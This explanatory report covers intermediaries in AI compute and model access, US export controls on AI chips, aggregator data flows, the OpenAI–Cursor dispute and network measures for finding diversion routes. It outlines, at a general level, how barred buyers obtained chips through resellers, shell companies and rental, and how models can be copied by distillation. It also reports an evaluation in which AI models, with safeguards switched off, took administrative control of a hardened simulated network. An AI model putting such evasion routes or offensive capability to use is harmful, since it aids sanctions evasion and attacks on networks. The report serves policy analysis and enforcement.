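# Resellers, Aggregators and Brokers of AI Computing Power and Model Access, and the Spread of Dual-Use Capability

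## What are intermediaries in AI compute and model access?

Intermediaries in AI are the companies and individuals that stand between the makers of AI chips and models and the people who use them. Some sell or rent compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Others sell access to models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Most of this trade is ordinary and legal. A hospital that wants eight AI servers buys them through a reseller, and a programmer who wants to try a dozen models would rather open one account than twelve. Governments take an interest because armies and criminals can use the same chips and models, and because the original seller often cannot tell who the final user is.

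Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents for business ties around 36 large model providers and found about 9,700 distinct organisations. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". A cloud firm that buys chips, rents them out and also trains its own models is both, so the supply chain as a whole looks more like a web. The path of a single chip, or of a single request to a model, is easier to follow.

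### One chip, from designer to end user

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has other companies make them, and its *2026 Annual Report* names these companies. Foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) such as TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Subcontractors including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, package and test the product.

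An NVIDIA AI chip is of little use until a server maker mounts it, often alongside seven others, in a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The server maker may sell that machine directly to a big cloud firm or to a distributor, which holds stock, gives credit and sells in smaller lots. Suppose the distributor sells it to a mid-sized cloud firm, which installs it in a data centre and rents it out by the hour. A biotech start-up rents it for three weeks to train a model on protein data. The start-up is the end user, meaning the party that finally uses the chip rather than the one that paid the supplier. NVIDIA may never find out who the start-up is, and the start-up may never know which building the chip is in.

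NVIDIA's accounts give some idea of how much the buyers of its products can differ from the users. Its *Segment Information* note separates direct customers (distributors, server makers, cloud firms, AI model makers and others that buy from NVIDIA itself) from indirect ones. For fiscal year 2026, the company estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This figure concerns lawful trade, and NVIDIA has to estimate it because the address on an invoice does not reliably show where the end customer is.

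### One request, from user to model

Suppose a programmer has written a tool that summarises contracts and has an account with an aggregator, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. Her software sends the aggregator a contract, an instruction, the name of a model and a key, which is a string of characters that identifies her account. The aggregator checks the key and her balance, puts the request into the form the model provider expects, attaches its own key and sends the request to the provider.

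The provider checks the aggregator's key and may filter the text for forbidden uses. Its servers then run the model and return a summary, and the provider bills the aggregator by the token (a word or piece of a word). The aggregator passes the summary back and charges the programmer, all within seconds. The provider has seen the contract and the aggregator's account, but it knows about the programmer only what the aggregator chooses to forward.

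In a cloud marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock, the cloud firm typically hosts the developer's model in its own data centres and bills the customer, so the developer may see neither the request nor the customer's name.

Every request to a model runs on a chip, so the supply chains for model access and computing power meet there. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, notes that the companies that allocate computing clusters for training also serve requests to finished models. A large cloud firm can therefore be an intermediary in both markets for the same customer at the same time.

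### Resellers, aggregators and brokers

A reseller buys chips, servers or model access and sells them on. For example, the distributor above buys fifty servers from the maker and sells ten of them to a university.

An aggregator offers many suppliers' models or compute through one account and one interface. OpenRouter, for example, lets a developer call models from dozens of companies with a single key.

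A broker arranges a deal between parties, with or without owning the goods. For example, a broker might introduce a company with idle rented chips to a laboratory that is short of them, and take a commission without handling the hardware.

The categories overlap, and many firms change role from one deal to the next. Cloud firms fit none of them neatly, since they buy chips, keep them and sell time on them. The literature also uses the term "intermediaries" in different ways. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, reserves it for specialist services such as fine-tuning and monitoring, which typically do not deal with end users. A wider definition, which covers any party that passes compute or model access from a supplier to a user, is more useful for examining who gets access to which compute and models.

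None of these roles implies wrongdoing. Diversion does, and it means passing controlled goods to a user or for a use that the licence or the rules do not allow. NVIDIA warns its investors that buyers may resell its products without authorisation on the "gray market", which is a broader term than diversion because a grey-market sale can breach a manufacturer's distribution terms without breaking any export law.

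### What separates a chip from an API key

A chip is a physical object with a serial number. It is in one place at a time, and customs officers can inspect its shipment. It also keeps working for years, so a chip that reached the wrong buyer in 2024 may well still be running in 2027. After delivery, the seller can do little except refuse repairs and support.

API access has almost the opposite properties. Fifty people in ten countries can share one account, and there is nothing to seize at a border. But the provider handles every request and can close the account immediately. It cannot take back the answers, so anyone who has saved a million of them still has them after the account is closed and can share them at no cost.

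Rented compute falls in between. The chip stays in the data centre, and the data-centre operator can end the tenant's access at once. The chip designer has no more control over the chip than it would after any other sale.

### How capability spreads

There are three main routes by which an AI capability can reach someone new, and intermediaries work on all of them.

The simplest way to get computing power is to buy the chips themselves. A buyer can install them in its own data centre and train or run whatever models it likes, without having to tell anyone else what the machines are doing. However, it needs enough chips, power and engineers, and the chips have to be physically shipped.

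Remote use means running AI work on a machine that someone else holds. The user may rent chips in another company's data centre, which leaves them free to choose the model and the purpose, or send requests to somebody else's model, which limits them to what the model's owner permits. Lawyers and officials mostly reserve the phrase "remote access" for rented chips.

The remaining route is distillation, which means copying a model through its outputs. The copier sends a model a very large number of requests, stores the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The copier never obtains the original model's parameters (the numbers set by training), and the new model gains some of the original's abilities but seldom all of them. Training the new model still takes compute, so a developer might combine routes by collecting the answers through a reseller of API access and doing the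 training on rented chips.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, which makes copying unnecessary. Anyone with enough compute can download and run such an open-weight model, and no provider can refuse them. *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute chokepoints partly obsolete, because use no longer has to pass through a few cloud firms. Such control is only partly obsolete because the models still have to run on somebody's chips.

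### Dual-use capability

A dual-use capability has both civilian uses and military, criminal or mass-harm uses. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because a system's owner and an attacker look for the same flaws. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that defenders were reporting significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and that the same models can strengthen attackers.

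The institute's hardest test of this to date is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no login for the network and must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

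These figures do not show what a member of the public could do with the released models, because AISI had switched the safeguards off. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and Help Net Security also reports that a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Even so, a few hundred dollars is not much of a barrier. If an attack of this kind costs that little, the main obstacles for most people are getting access to the model and the safeguards that come with it, and an intermediary can change both.

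Access to the best model is also only one factor. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its internal cyber evaluations. Later tests showed narrower gaps, but the institute cautioned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the frontier's more recent jumps.

### The basic terms of export control

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular destination or recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants the licences that matter most for AI chips. Its rules cover the first shipment out of the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer between parties inside a foreign country.

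BIS may review a licence application case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means the applicant should expect a refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Licences can also carry conditions, and the rule's text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount that US customers receive for domestic use. NVIDIA reports a February 2026 licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific Chinese customers. Under that licence, every chip must first be inspected in the United States, which makes it subject to a 25% import tariff. NVIDIA had earned nothing from the licence at the time of its report.

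The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of parties that exporters need a licence to supply. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses these licences. A listing can also bind companies outside the United States. When BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries in 2023, foundries needed a licence to send them finished chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains.

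The US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Halving the precision to double the speed therefore leaves TPP unchanged. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

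In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The idea comes from banking, where it is used to combat money laundering. *Beyond Training* discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require such checks by companies that rent out compute for advanced AI development. Under the January 2026 rule, a licence is already conditional on the Chinese recipient screening its own users, so that no barred party can use the chips remotely.

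### Why a rule on the first sale can miss the end user

The simplest control is to forbid the designer or server maker to sell to certain buyers. Those buyers could get round it by purchasing through a subsidiary in another country, which BIS addressed in 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a worldwide licence requirement for any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An independent distributor with no Chinese owner passes this ownership test but could then resell to a barred buyer. That would break the law, because re-exports and transfers also need licences, but the duty to comply falls on a party that the first seller may not know, possibly in a country where US investigators have little reach.

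Renting was harder to regulate because no goods change hands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, since it shipped the user no commodity, software or technology. As a result, companies that could not buy the chips could rent them in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale also reports BIS's view that an existing rule already required a licence where a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of a data centre's total compute. Whether a licence was needed below that share was much less clear until a US rule of November 2026 extended the controls to large-scale rental.

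A data centre's customers can also change after the chips are sold. It can serve a German retailer in spring and a Chinese laboratory in autumn without moving any chips, and everything the operator told the seller may still have been true on the day of the sale. The National Law Review (2026) therefore advises suppliers to look for changes of use after delivery, rather than stopping at the original export.

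A model provider checks the account holder. When that is a reseller or an aggregator, the provider has checked the intermediary but not necessarily its customers. If the provider's terms exclude users in a certain country, it depends on the intermediary to turn them away.

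## Which authorised firms concentrate access to compute and models?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide the largest share of authorised access to AI. Together they received about 61% of global cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Each also runs a marketplace that offers other developers' models, including some that compete with its own. The rest of the authorised trade goes through server makers, distributors, smaller clouds that mainly rent out AI chips, and aggregators such as OpenRouter. A company's influence over access depends largely on whether it owns computing capacity or only passes requests to companies that do.

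### The large clouds

Synergy Research Group, an analyst firm, estimates each quarter how much customers spend on rented servers, rented software platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts. The table combines its estimates from Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

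| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| All three | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Whole market | $129bn | $143bn | $168bn |

AWS lost three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. Its revenue rose by 39%, to $46bn, but the market grew by 55%. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7bn, although this includes sales of Google's own AI chips to other data-centre operators. The next largest providers, Oracle and Alibaba, each had about 4% of the market.

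These shares are only a rough guide to who controls AI computing, because they also cover ordinary databases and websites. Synergy estimates, according to TelecomTV, that AI-specific services make up around a third of the market, which would be about $56bn in the third quarter. Analysts also define the market differently. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that the analyst firm Omdia gave AWS 32% for the third quarter of 2025. Synergy's figures imply about 29% for the same quarter.

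A large cloud firm rents out chips it has bought or designed, by the hour or under contracts that can last years. It makes money if the rent over a chip's working life exceeds the cost of the chip, the building and the electricity. An idle chip earns nothing, so cloud firms have reason to sign customers up in advance. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that AWS had a backlog of $244bn in unfulfilled orders at the end of 2025.

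The cloud firm, rather than the chip designer, holds the customer's name, payment details and usage records, and it can close the account.

### Sellers of servers and brokers of spare capacity

Server makers and distributors fall outside Synergy's count because they sell machines instead of renting them out. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro earns the difference between the price of the finished machine and the cost of making it, including the chips. A distributor adds a mark-up to cover the cost of holding stock and giving credit.

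Both know who placed the order and where the machines went. They have little control over a machine after delivery, but they can refuse the next order. Refusing matters most when chips are scarce, because they then decide which customers wait.

Marketplaces for spare capacity can operate without owning any machines. Vast.ai, for example, lists other people's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and takes a share of the rent. The marketplace holds the renter's account and can close it. The machine's owner can withdraw the machine but may know little about the renter.

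### Clouds that mainly rent out GPUs

Analysts call newer cloud firms that specialise in AI chips "neoclouds". Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as the leaders, and describes CoreWeave as the most direct challenger to the large clouds. Many of the smaller neoclouds are start-ups or former cryptocurrency miners, according to TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*.

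Neoclouds had about 5% of the whole cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, and Synergy Research Group says their share of AI services was substantially larger. If all their revenue came from AI, and AI was a third of the market, their share of AI services would be about 15%. This estimate is rough, partly because analysts define neoclouds differently. TechInsights includes OpenAI and its chatbot subscriptions, while Synergy puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate category of companies that sell access to models.

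A neocloud has much the same business model as a large cloud but sells fewer other services. Price is one attraction, and DIGIT reports that some neoclouds rent GPUs for as much as 85% less than the large clouds, though the typical discount is smaller. The low prices may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, which would leave customers with fewer providers.

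SpaceX entered the market in 2026 and reached a share of about 3% by the third quarter. It had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, and now rents some of its computing power to Grok's competitors, including Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes a contract under which Reflection pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for GPUs in the Colossus 2 data centre. The full term would cost about $6.3 billion, but after the first three months either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

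Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25bn a month, a figure that Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* attributes to TechCrunch. A developer can therefore have its own model, customers and safety rules while depending on a direct competitor for computing power. If SpaceX gave notice, Reflection would have three months to find a replacement, at the same time as every other firm short of chips was looking.

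### The cloud firms' model marketplaces

Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI Model Garden and Microsoft's Foundry let cloud customers call models from several developers through their existing accounts. The cloud firm earns money on the computing and, depending on the contract, on the model too. The contracts that divide this revenue are mostly private, and Cen and colleagues list private deals as a gap in their map of the industry.

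According to Omdia, AWS said in early 2026 that Bedrock's annualised revenue was several billion dollars and that customer spending had risen by 60% in a single quarter. In late 2025, Bedrock offered Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 18 open-weight models, while Google had added the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 to its catalogue.

A model developer's restrictions still apply when a customer buys access through a cloud firm. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which cover customers who buy directly, restrict resale and forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, including by training competing models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains almost the same clause for customers who use Claude through Amazon. Both also require the customer to warn its own users that factual claims in the model's answers may be wrong. Anthropic's conditions can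 therefore apply to someone who has never had an account with Anthropic, though Anthropic may have to rely on Amazon or Amazon's customer to notice a breach.

Under OpenAI's standard *Business Terms*, a business can connect its own application to OpenAI's models and let its users send requests through it, but is responsible for what those users do. It may not share login details with third parties, or resell or lease access to its account. An accountancy firm could therefore sell a tax assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, but not its API key. An intermediary that resells access needs a separate agreement, which unauthorised API resellers do not have.

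### Aggregators

OpenRouter is the best-documented independent aggregator. When it raised $113 million in May 2026, it reported 25 trillion tokens a week and more than 8 million users. In August, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) claimed more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 400 models and more than 10 million developers and companies. If both token figures are right, its weekly volume almost tripled in three months. These numbers come from the company's own announcements, the first aimed at investors and the second at customers who might worry about the sale.

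Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for around $8bn, according to unnamed sources in Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model*. OpenRouter had about 90 employees at the time. Stripe was mostly buying its position between developers and model providers, along with the software and customer accounts that go with it.

An aggregator can charge a fee on top of the provider's price, or keep the difference if it buys at a discount. It also has some influence over which provider gets the business, because several hosts offer many of the same models and its software chooses among them. OpenRouter promised in August that routing would continue to depend on what is best for the user. That promise matters commercially because Alphabet's growth fund and NVIDIA's venture arm invested in OpenRouter's May funding round, and Alphabet's subsidiary Google sells models through OpenRouter.

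Firms called "aggregators" run quite different businesses. Together AI offers many open-weight models through one API and also rents out GPUs, and Synergy counts it among the fastest-growing neoclouds. Hugging Face is best known as a public library of open-weight models, but it also passes API requests to companies that run those models. It can close an API user's account but cannot disable a model that someone has already downloaded.

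### What the provider sees when a request goes through OpenRouter

To use OpenRouter, the programmer whose tool summarises contracts opens an account and creates an API key. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* make her responsible for all activity under that key, even if someone has stolen it, unless the theft directly results from a breach by OpenRouter. If she works for a company, an administrator can set the rules for everyone on the account, such as whether OpenRouter logs their prompts.

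Her settings then restrict where the request can go. If she has opted out of training, OpenRouter does not send her requests to providers that train on customers' text, according to its documentation. She can also limit her requests to providers that do not store prompts or answers. Enterprise customers can also keep all processing inside the European Union, according to OpenRouter's support pages.

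Customers' text passes through OpenRouter on its way to the provider. According to its documentation, OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, including the number of tokens and the response time. It screens requests to detect child sexual abuse material, even when the customer has chosen zero data retention, and may keep flagged content for human review. It also sorts a small sample of prompts into categories for its public rankings, but does not link them to the customer's account unless the customer has agreed to let OpenRouter use their text. Customers cannot have their activity logs deleted.

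Logging the prompts themselves is optional. A customer who turns on logging gives OpenRouter a perpetual licence to use and distribute the content commercially, according to *OpenRouter Terms of Service*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms.

The model provider receives the text and OpenRouter's key, but not necessarily the programmer's name. It can store the exchange under its own policy, but it cannot see what she sends to other providers through the same account. OpenRouter can link all of those requests to one customer, although it may record only metadata.

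Each company limits its responsibility for what the next one does. ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Privacy Policy* notes that OpenRouter disclaims responsibility for how providers treat the text they receive. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* require the customer to accept each model provider's terms and make the customer solely responsible for any violation, though a customer with access to 400 models is unlikely to have read them all. Providers' terms can also change without any change to OpenRouter's own policy, according to ConductAtlas, which has found similar clauses on 283 platforms.

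The chain can be even longer, because the enterprise terms let customers offer the service to their own customers. Suppose the programmer sells her tool to a law firm. The provider deals with OpenRouter, OpenRouter deals with the programmer, and only the programmer knows the firm. If someone at the firm misuses the model, the provider can block the request or, in the extreme case, stop serving OpenRouter. OpenRouter can suspend the programmer, but that would cut off all her other clients too, and only the programmer can remove just the one user.

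Hiding the user's identity can also be the purpose of a legitimate service. The search company DuckDuckGo offers a chat service that anonymises requests before passing them to the companies that run the models. For two open-weight models on servers belonging to a company called Tinfoil, it also uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that prevents Tinfoil from reading either the question or the answer. Tinfoil has agreed to this arrangement, which is designed to keep it from knowing who is using the models or for what. A model host's inability to identify a user is therefore poor evidence that an intermediary is acting without permission.

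### Why access concentrates

Cloud computing is concentrated mainly because capacity is scarce and expensive. Early in 2026, AWS expected to spend about $200bn on capital investment that year, up from nearly $132bn in 2025, according to Omdia. Few companies can raise that much money, and those that do also tend to get better terms from suppliers because they buy in bulk and are safer credit risks than start-ups. Cen and colleagues make the general point that a company that controls a scarce input can set the conditions of access and make it harder for others to enter.

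Volume discounts do not seem to be decisive, because DIGIT's figures suggest that the largest clouds often charge more than some neoclouds. Customers of the largest clouds are presumably paying for other things as well, such as the convenience of running AI next to data and software that are already there.

Aggregators concentrate demand for a different reason. They let a developer use many providers through one contract, bill and interface. Rachel Brindley of Omdia says that businesses increasingly require access to several models, because it protects them against failures and helps control costs. Computer Weekly reports her comment in connection with the large clouds, but the same demand would benefit OpenRouter. As an aggregator gains customers, it becomes more attractive to model providers, who can reach all those customers through one connection.

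### What limits their power

OpenRouter's 10 trillion tokens a day measure the demand that passes through it, not computing capacity it controls. If OpenRouter shut down, the supply of computing would not fall, because the models would still be running on the same machines. Developers could open accounts with the providers or move to a competitor, though this would be a nuisance. The closure of a large neocloud would be more serious because its customers would have to find other chips, possibly when none were available.

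A company can also enter the routing business without building a data centre. *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, October 2026) reports on TrustedRouter, one of a growing number of start-ups that offer to send requests to different models. Matching OpenRouter's size would be much harder, but a customer who only needs a router has alternatives.

Cloud marketplaces compete with each other because several of them sell the same models. According to the news summary *China shuts down Manus acquisition*, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership in 2026 so that OpenAI could sell through Amazon and other clouds. Businesses that want an OpenAI model therefore depend less on Microsoft. The change does less to protect them from OpenAI, which still decides who may offer its closed models.

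Model developers also sell directly. Their platforms are now large enough that Synergy ranks them as cloud providers, and it put Anthropic at about 2% of the market and OpenAI at 1% in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX and Google own data centres as well as models and sales channels. This integration makes a developer less dependent on outside intermediaries, but it may also leave customers with fewer independent companies to buy from.

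### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 tested a supplier's power over a large intermediary. In August, SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that gives developers access to models from several companies, for $60bn in stock. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, but their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owner.

On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract on 12 November, and that Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company was not confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms of service. It alleges that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and says that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also argued that it had to take more care over who used its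 forthcoming Astra model. It did not accuse Cursor's ordinary customers of doing anything wrong.

OpenAI also stood to gain commercially, because it has its own programming tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn model access into a competitive weapon. Safety, distrust of a rival and commercial advantage were all reasons to withdraw, so it is not clear from the public record how much each mattered.

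The cut-off never took place. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the details or the price. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market flotation and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer, but Clubic stresses that neither explanation is confirmed.

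OpenAI could credibly threaten to cut off Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60bn, and it won new conditions after doing so. But OpenAI also stood to lose from a cut-off, because an intermediary with many customers is valuable to its supplier. Even after a cut-off, as IDC pointed out in September, developers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI would then have dealt with each developer's account directly, and would have known more about who was using its models than when Cursor bought the access for them.

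## How do network measures identify the most important intermediaries?

Network measures use a list of who supplies whom to score each party's importance. Different measures give high scores to parties that have many customers, are the only route to a particular buyer, or supply other large suppliers. On public data from 2022 to 2026, most measures rank the same few companies at the top, including Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are much worse at finding a small reseller that ships chips to a barred buyer, partly because of the formulas but mostly because such a reseller's sales are not in the data.

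### A ten-party network

Suppose a chip maker, M, supplies a cloud firm, H, which rents chips to four ordinary customers (a, b, c and d). M also sells to a reseller, R. R sells to a shell company, T, which does no real business of its own and passes the chips to two buyers, x and y, whom export rules bar from having them. In the network, an arrow runs from supplier to customer for each of these nine relationships. The four suppliers score as follows.

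| | Degree | Betweenness | Betweenness, counting only routes from M to x and y | Parties reached within two steps | PageRank (M = 1) | SpringRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker M | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Cloud firm H | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.43 | 0.8 |
| Reseller R | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.43 | 0.8 |
| Shell company T | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.21 | −0.2 |

Degree is the number of parties that a person or company deals with directly. Busy companies have a high degree, and H has the highest. A reseller with one supplier and one customer has a degree of 2 whether it sells school laptops or smuggled servers.

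Betweenness centrality is a count of how often a party lies on the shortest routes between other parties. Linton Freeman published the standard version in 1977:

$$C_B(v)=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from party *s* to party *t*, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through *v*. If there are two shortest routes and *v* is on one of them, *v* gets half a point.

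In the example, every route follows the arrows. H lies on four routes, from M to each of H's four customers. R lies on three (M to T, M to x and M to y). T lies on four, from R and M to each of x and y. The shell company therefore ties with the cloud firm, although it has only three direct contacts and the cloud firm has five.

*A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* reports Stephen Borgatti's argument that the basic questions about a network flow are how often traffic passes through a party and how long it takes to arrive. Betweenness addresses how often, but assumes that traffic takes the shortest route. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud firm trying to keep its costs down, but less so for a smuggler, who may add a step or two on purpose.

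An investigator who cares only about x and y can count only the routes from M to one of them. H then drops from 4 to 0, while R and T score 2 each. This is a much better result, but it requires knowing who the barred buyers are and which companies they trade under, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

### Replaceability

Now suppose R sets up another shell company, U, which also sells to x and y. T's betweenness falls from 4 to 2, because U now carries half of the routes to x and y, and R's rises from 3 to 4. If the authorities close T, x and y still get their chips through U, but closing R cuts off their supply.

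T's replaceability has changed, meaning how easily the network restores a flow when one intermediary disappears. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this from the customer's side with a person who wants to get a request to a university chancellor. Anyone who has to pass the request on can delay or block it, but the requester depends less on each go-between if there is more than one channel.

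R may be replaceable too. If another reseller, Q, also buys from M and sells to both shells, R and Q each have a betweenness of 2, and T and U each have 3. T's score has gone up, although closing T alone still achieves nothing. No single closure now stops the flow, and the authorities would have to remove both resellers or both shells. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of parties as well as score each one.

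A university course page, also called *Betweenness Centrality*, makes the common claim that removing the parties with the highest betweenness disrupts a network the most. The claim is about traffic in general. In the version with two resellers and two shells, H has the highest score, but removing it would cut off four lawful customers without affecting x or y.

Betweenness also covers only the routes that exist now. It does not measure how easily an intermediary could be replaced, which affects where enforcement would do most good. If R can register a new shell company in a week, T is easy to replace even when it is the only shell in the network. R is much harder to replace if M approves new resellers only after months of checks. Judging this requires knowing about company registration and M's sales policy, which the diagram does not include.

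### PageRank and SpringRank

PageRank, which became famous as a way to rank web pages, depends on who a party's contacts are as well as how many it has. Imagine someone who starts at a random party, follows a random arrow to one of its customers, then another from there, and now and then jumps to a random place and starts again. A party's PageRank is the share of time this walker spends there. In symbols:

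$$P(v)=c+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{P(u)}{k_u}$$

The sum covers all of *v*'s suppliers, $k_u$ is the number of customers supplier *u* has, *d* is the chance of following an arrow instead of jumping (usually 0.85), and *c* is a constant that accounts for the jumps.

When arrows run from supplier to customer, T has the highest PageRank of the ten parties, at 2.2 times M's. R's only customer is T, so a walker who follows an arrow from R always reaches T. M has the lowest PageRank because it has no supplier. If the arrows ran from customer to supplier, M would rank first, with about 7.5 times the score of an end buyer, and T would fall behind M, H and R. A PageRank table is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which way the arrows point.

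SpringRank is designed to show how far upstream a party is. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, treat each arrow as a spring with a natural length of one. They then look for the positions that leave the springs under the least total strain:

$$H(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j-1)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the rank of party *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* supplies *j*. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives linear equations that a computer can solve in seconds even for millions of parties. Under these equations, a party's rank is an average over its relationships, in which each customer contributes its own rank plus one and each supplier contributes its own rank minus one.

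In the ten-party network, every spring can have its natural length. M is at the top, H and R are one step down, T and H's customers (a, b, c and d) are two steps down, and x and y are at the bottom. The scores in the table are shifted so that the average rank is zero. T has the same rank as H's customers, who are ordinary buyers, because SpringRank measures a party's position in the chain, not whether anyone depends on it.

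When a supplier bypasses an intermediary, SpringRank cannot place every buyer exactly one step below each of its suppliers. If M also sold directly to T, T should be one step below both M and R, but R should itself be one step below M. The solution with the least strain puts R two-thirds of a step below M, and T two-thirds of a step below R. Two companies that supply only each other, in equal measure, get the same rank, so SpringRank can handle circular relationships. These are common in AI because chip makers and cloud firms often invest in their own customers.

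De Bacco and colleagues tested the method by hiding a fifth of the interactions in a dataset and predicting their direction. It often did better than the alternatives. Their real data came from animal behaviour, university hiring, social support networks and sport, and the method assumes that parties mostly deal with others of similar rank, which is not the case when a chip designer sells directly to a university. De Bacco and colleagues also criticise PageRank and its relatives for giving high scores to a few important parties and revealing little about the rest, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to find small resellers.

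### Bridges and concentration

Cross-community degree is the number of direct contacts a party has outside its own group. An algorithm usually forms the groups by putting together parties that deal a lot with each other. A high score suggests that the party connects parts of the industry that otherwise have little contact.

Cross-community degree depends heavily on where the boundary between groups falls. If M is in a group with H and its customers, and R is in a group with T, x and y, then M and R each have a cross-community degree of 1 and all the others have 0. If M is in R's group instead, which is just as defensible, R drops to 0 and H rises to 1.

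The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) describes a whole market rather than one party. It is the sum of the squared market shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

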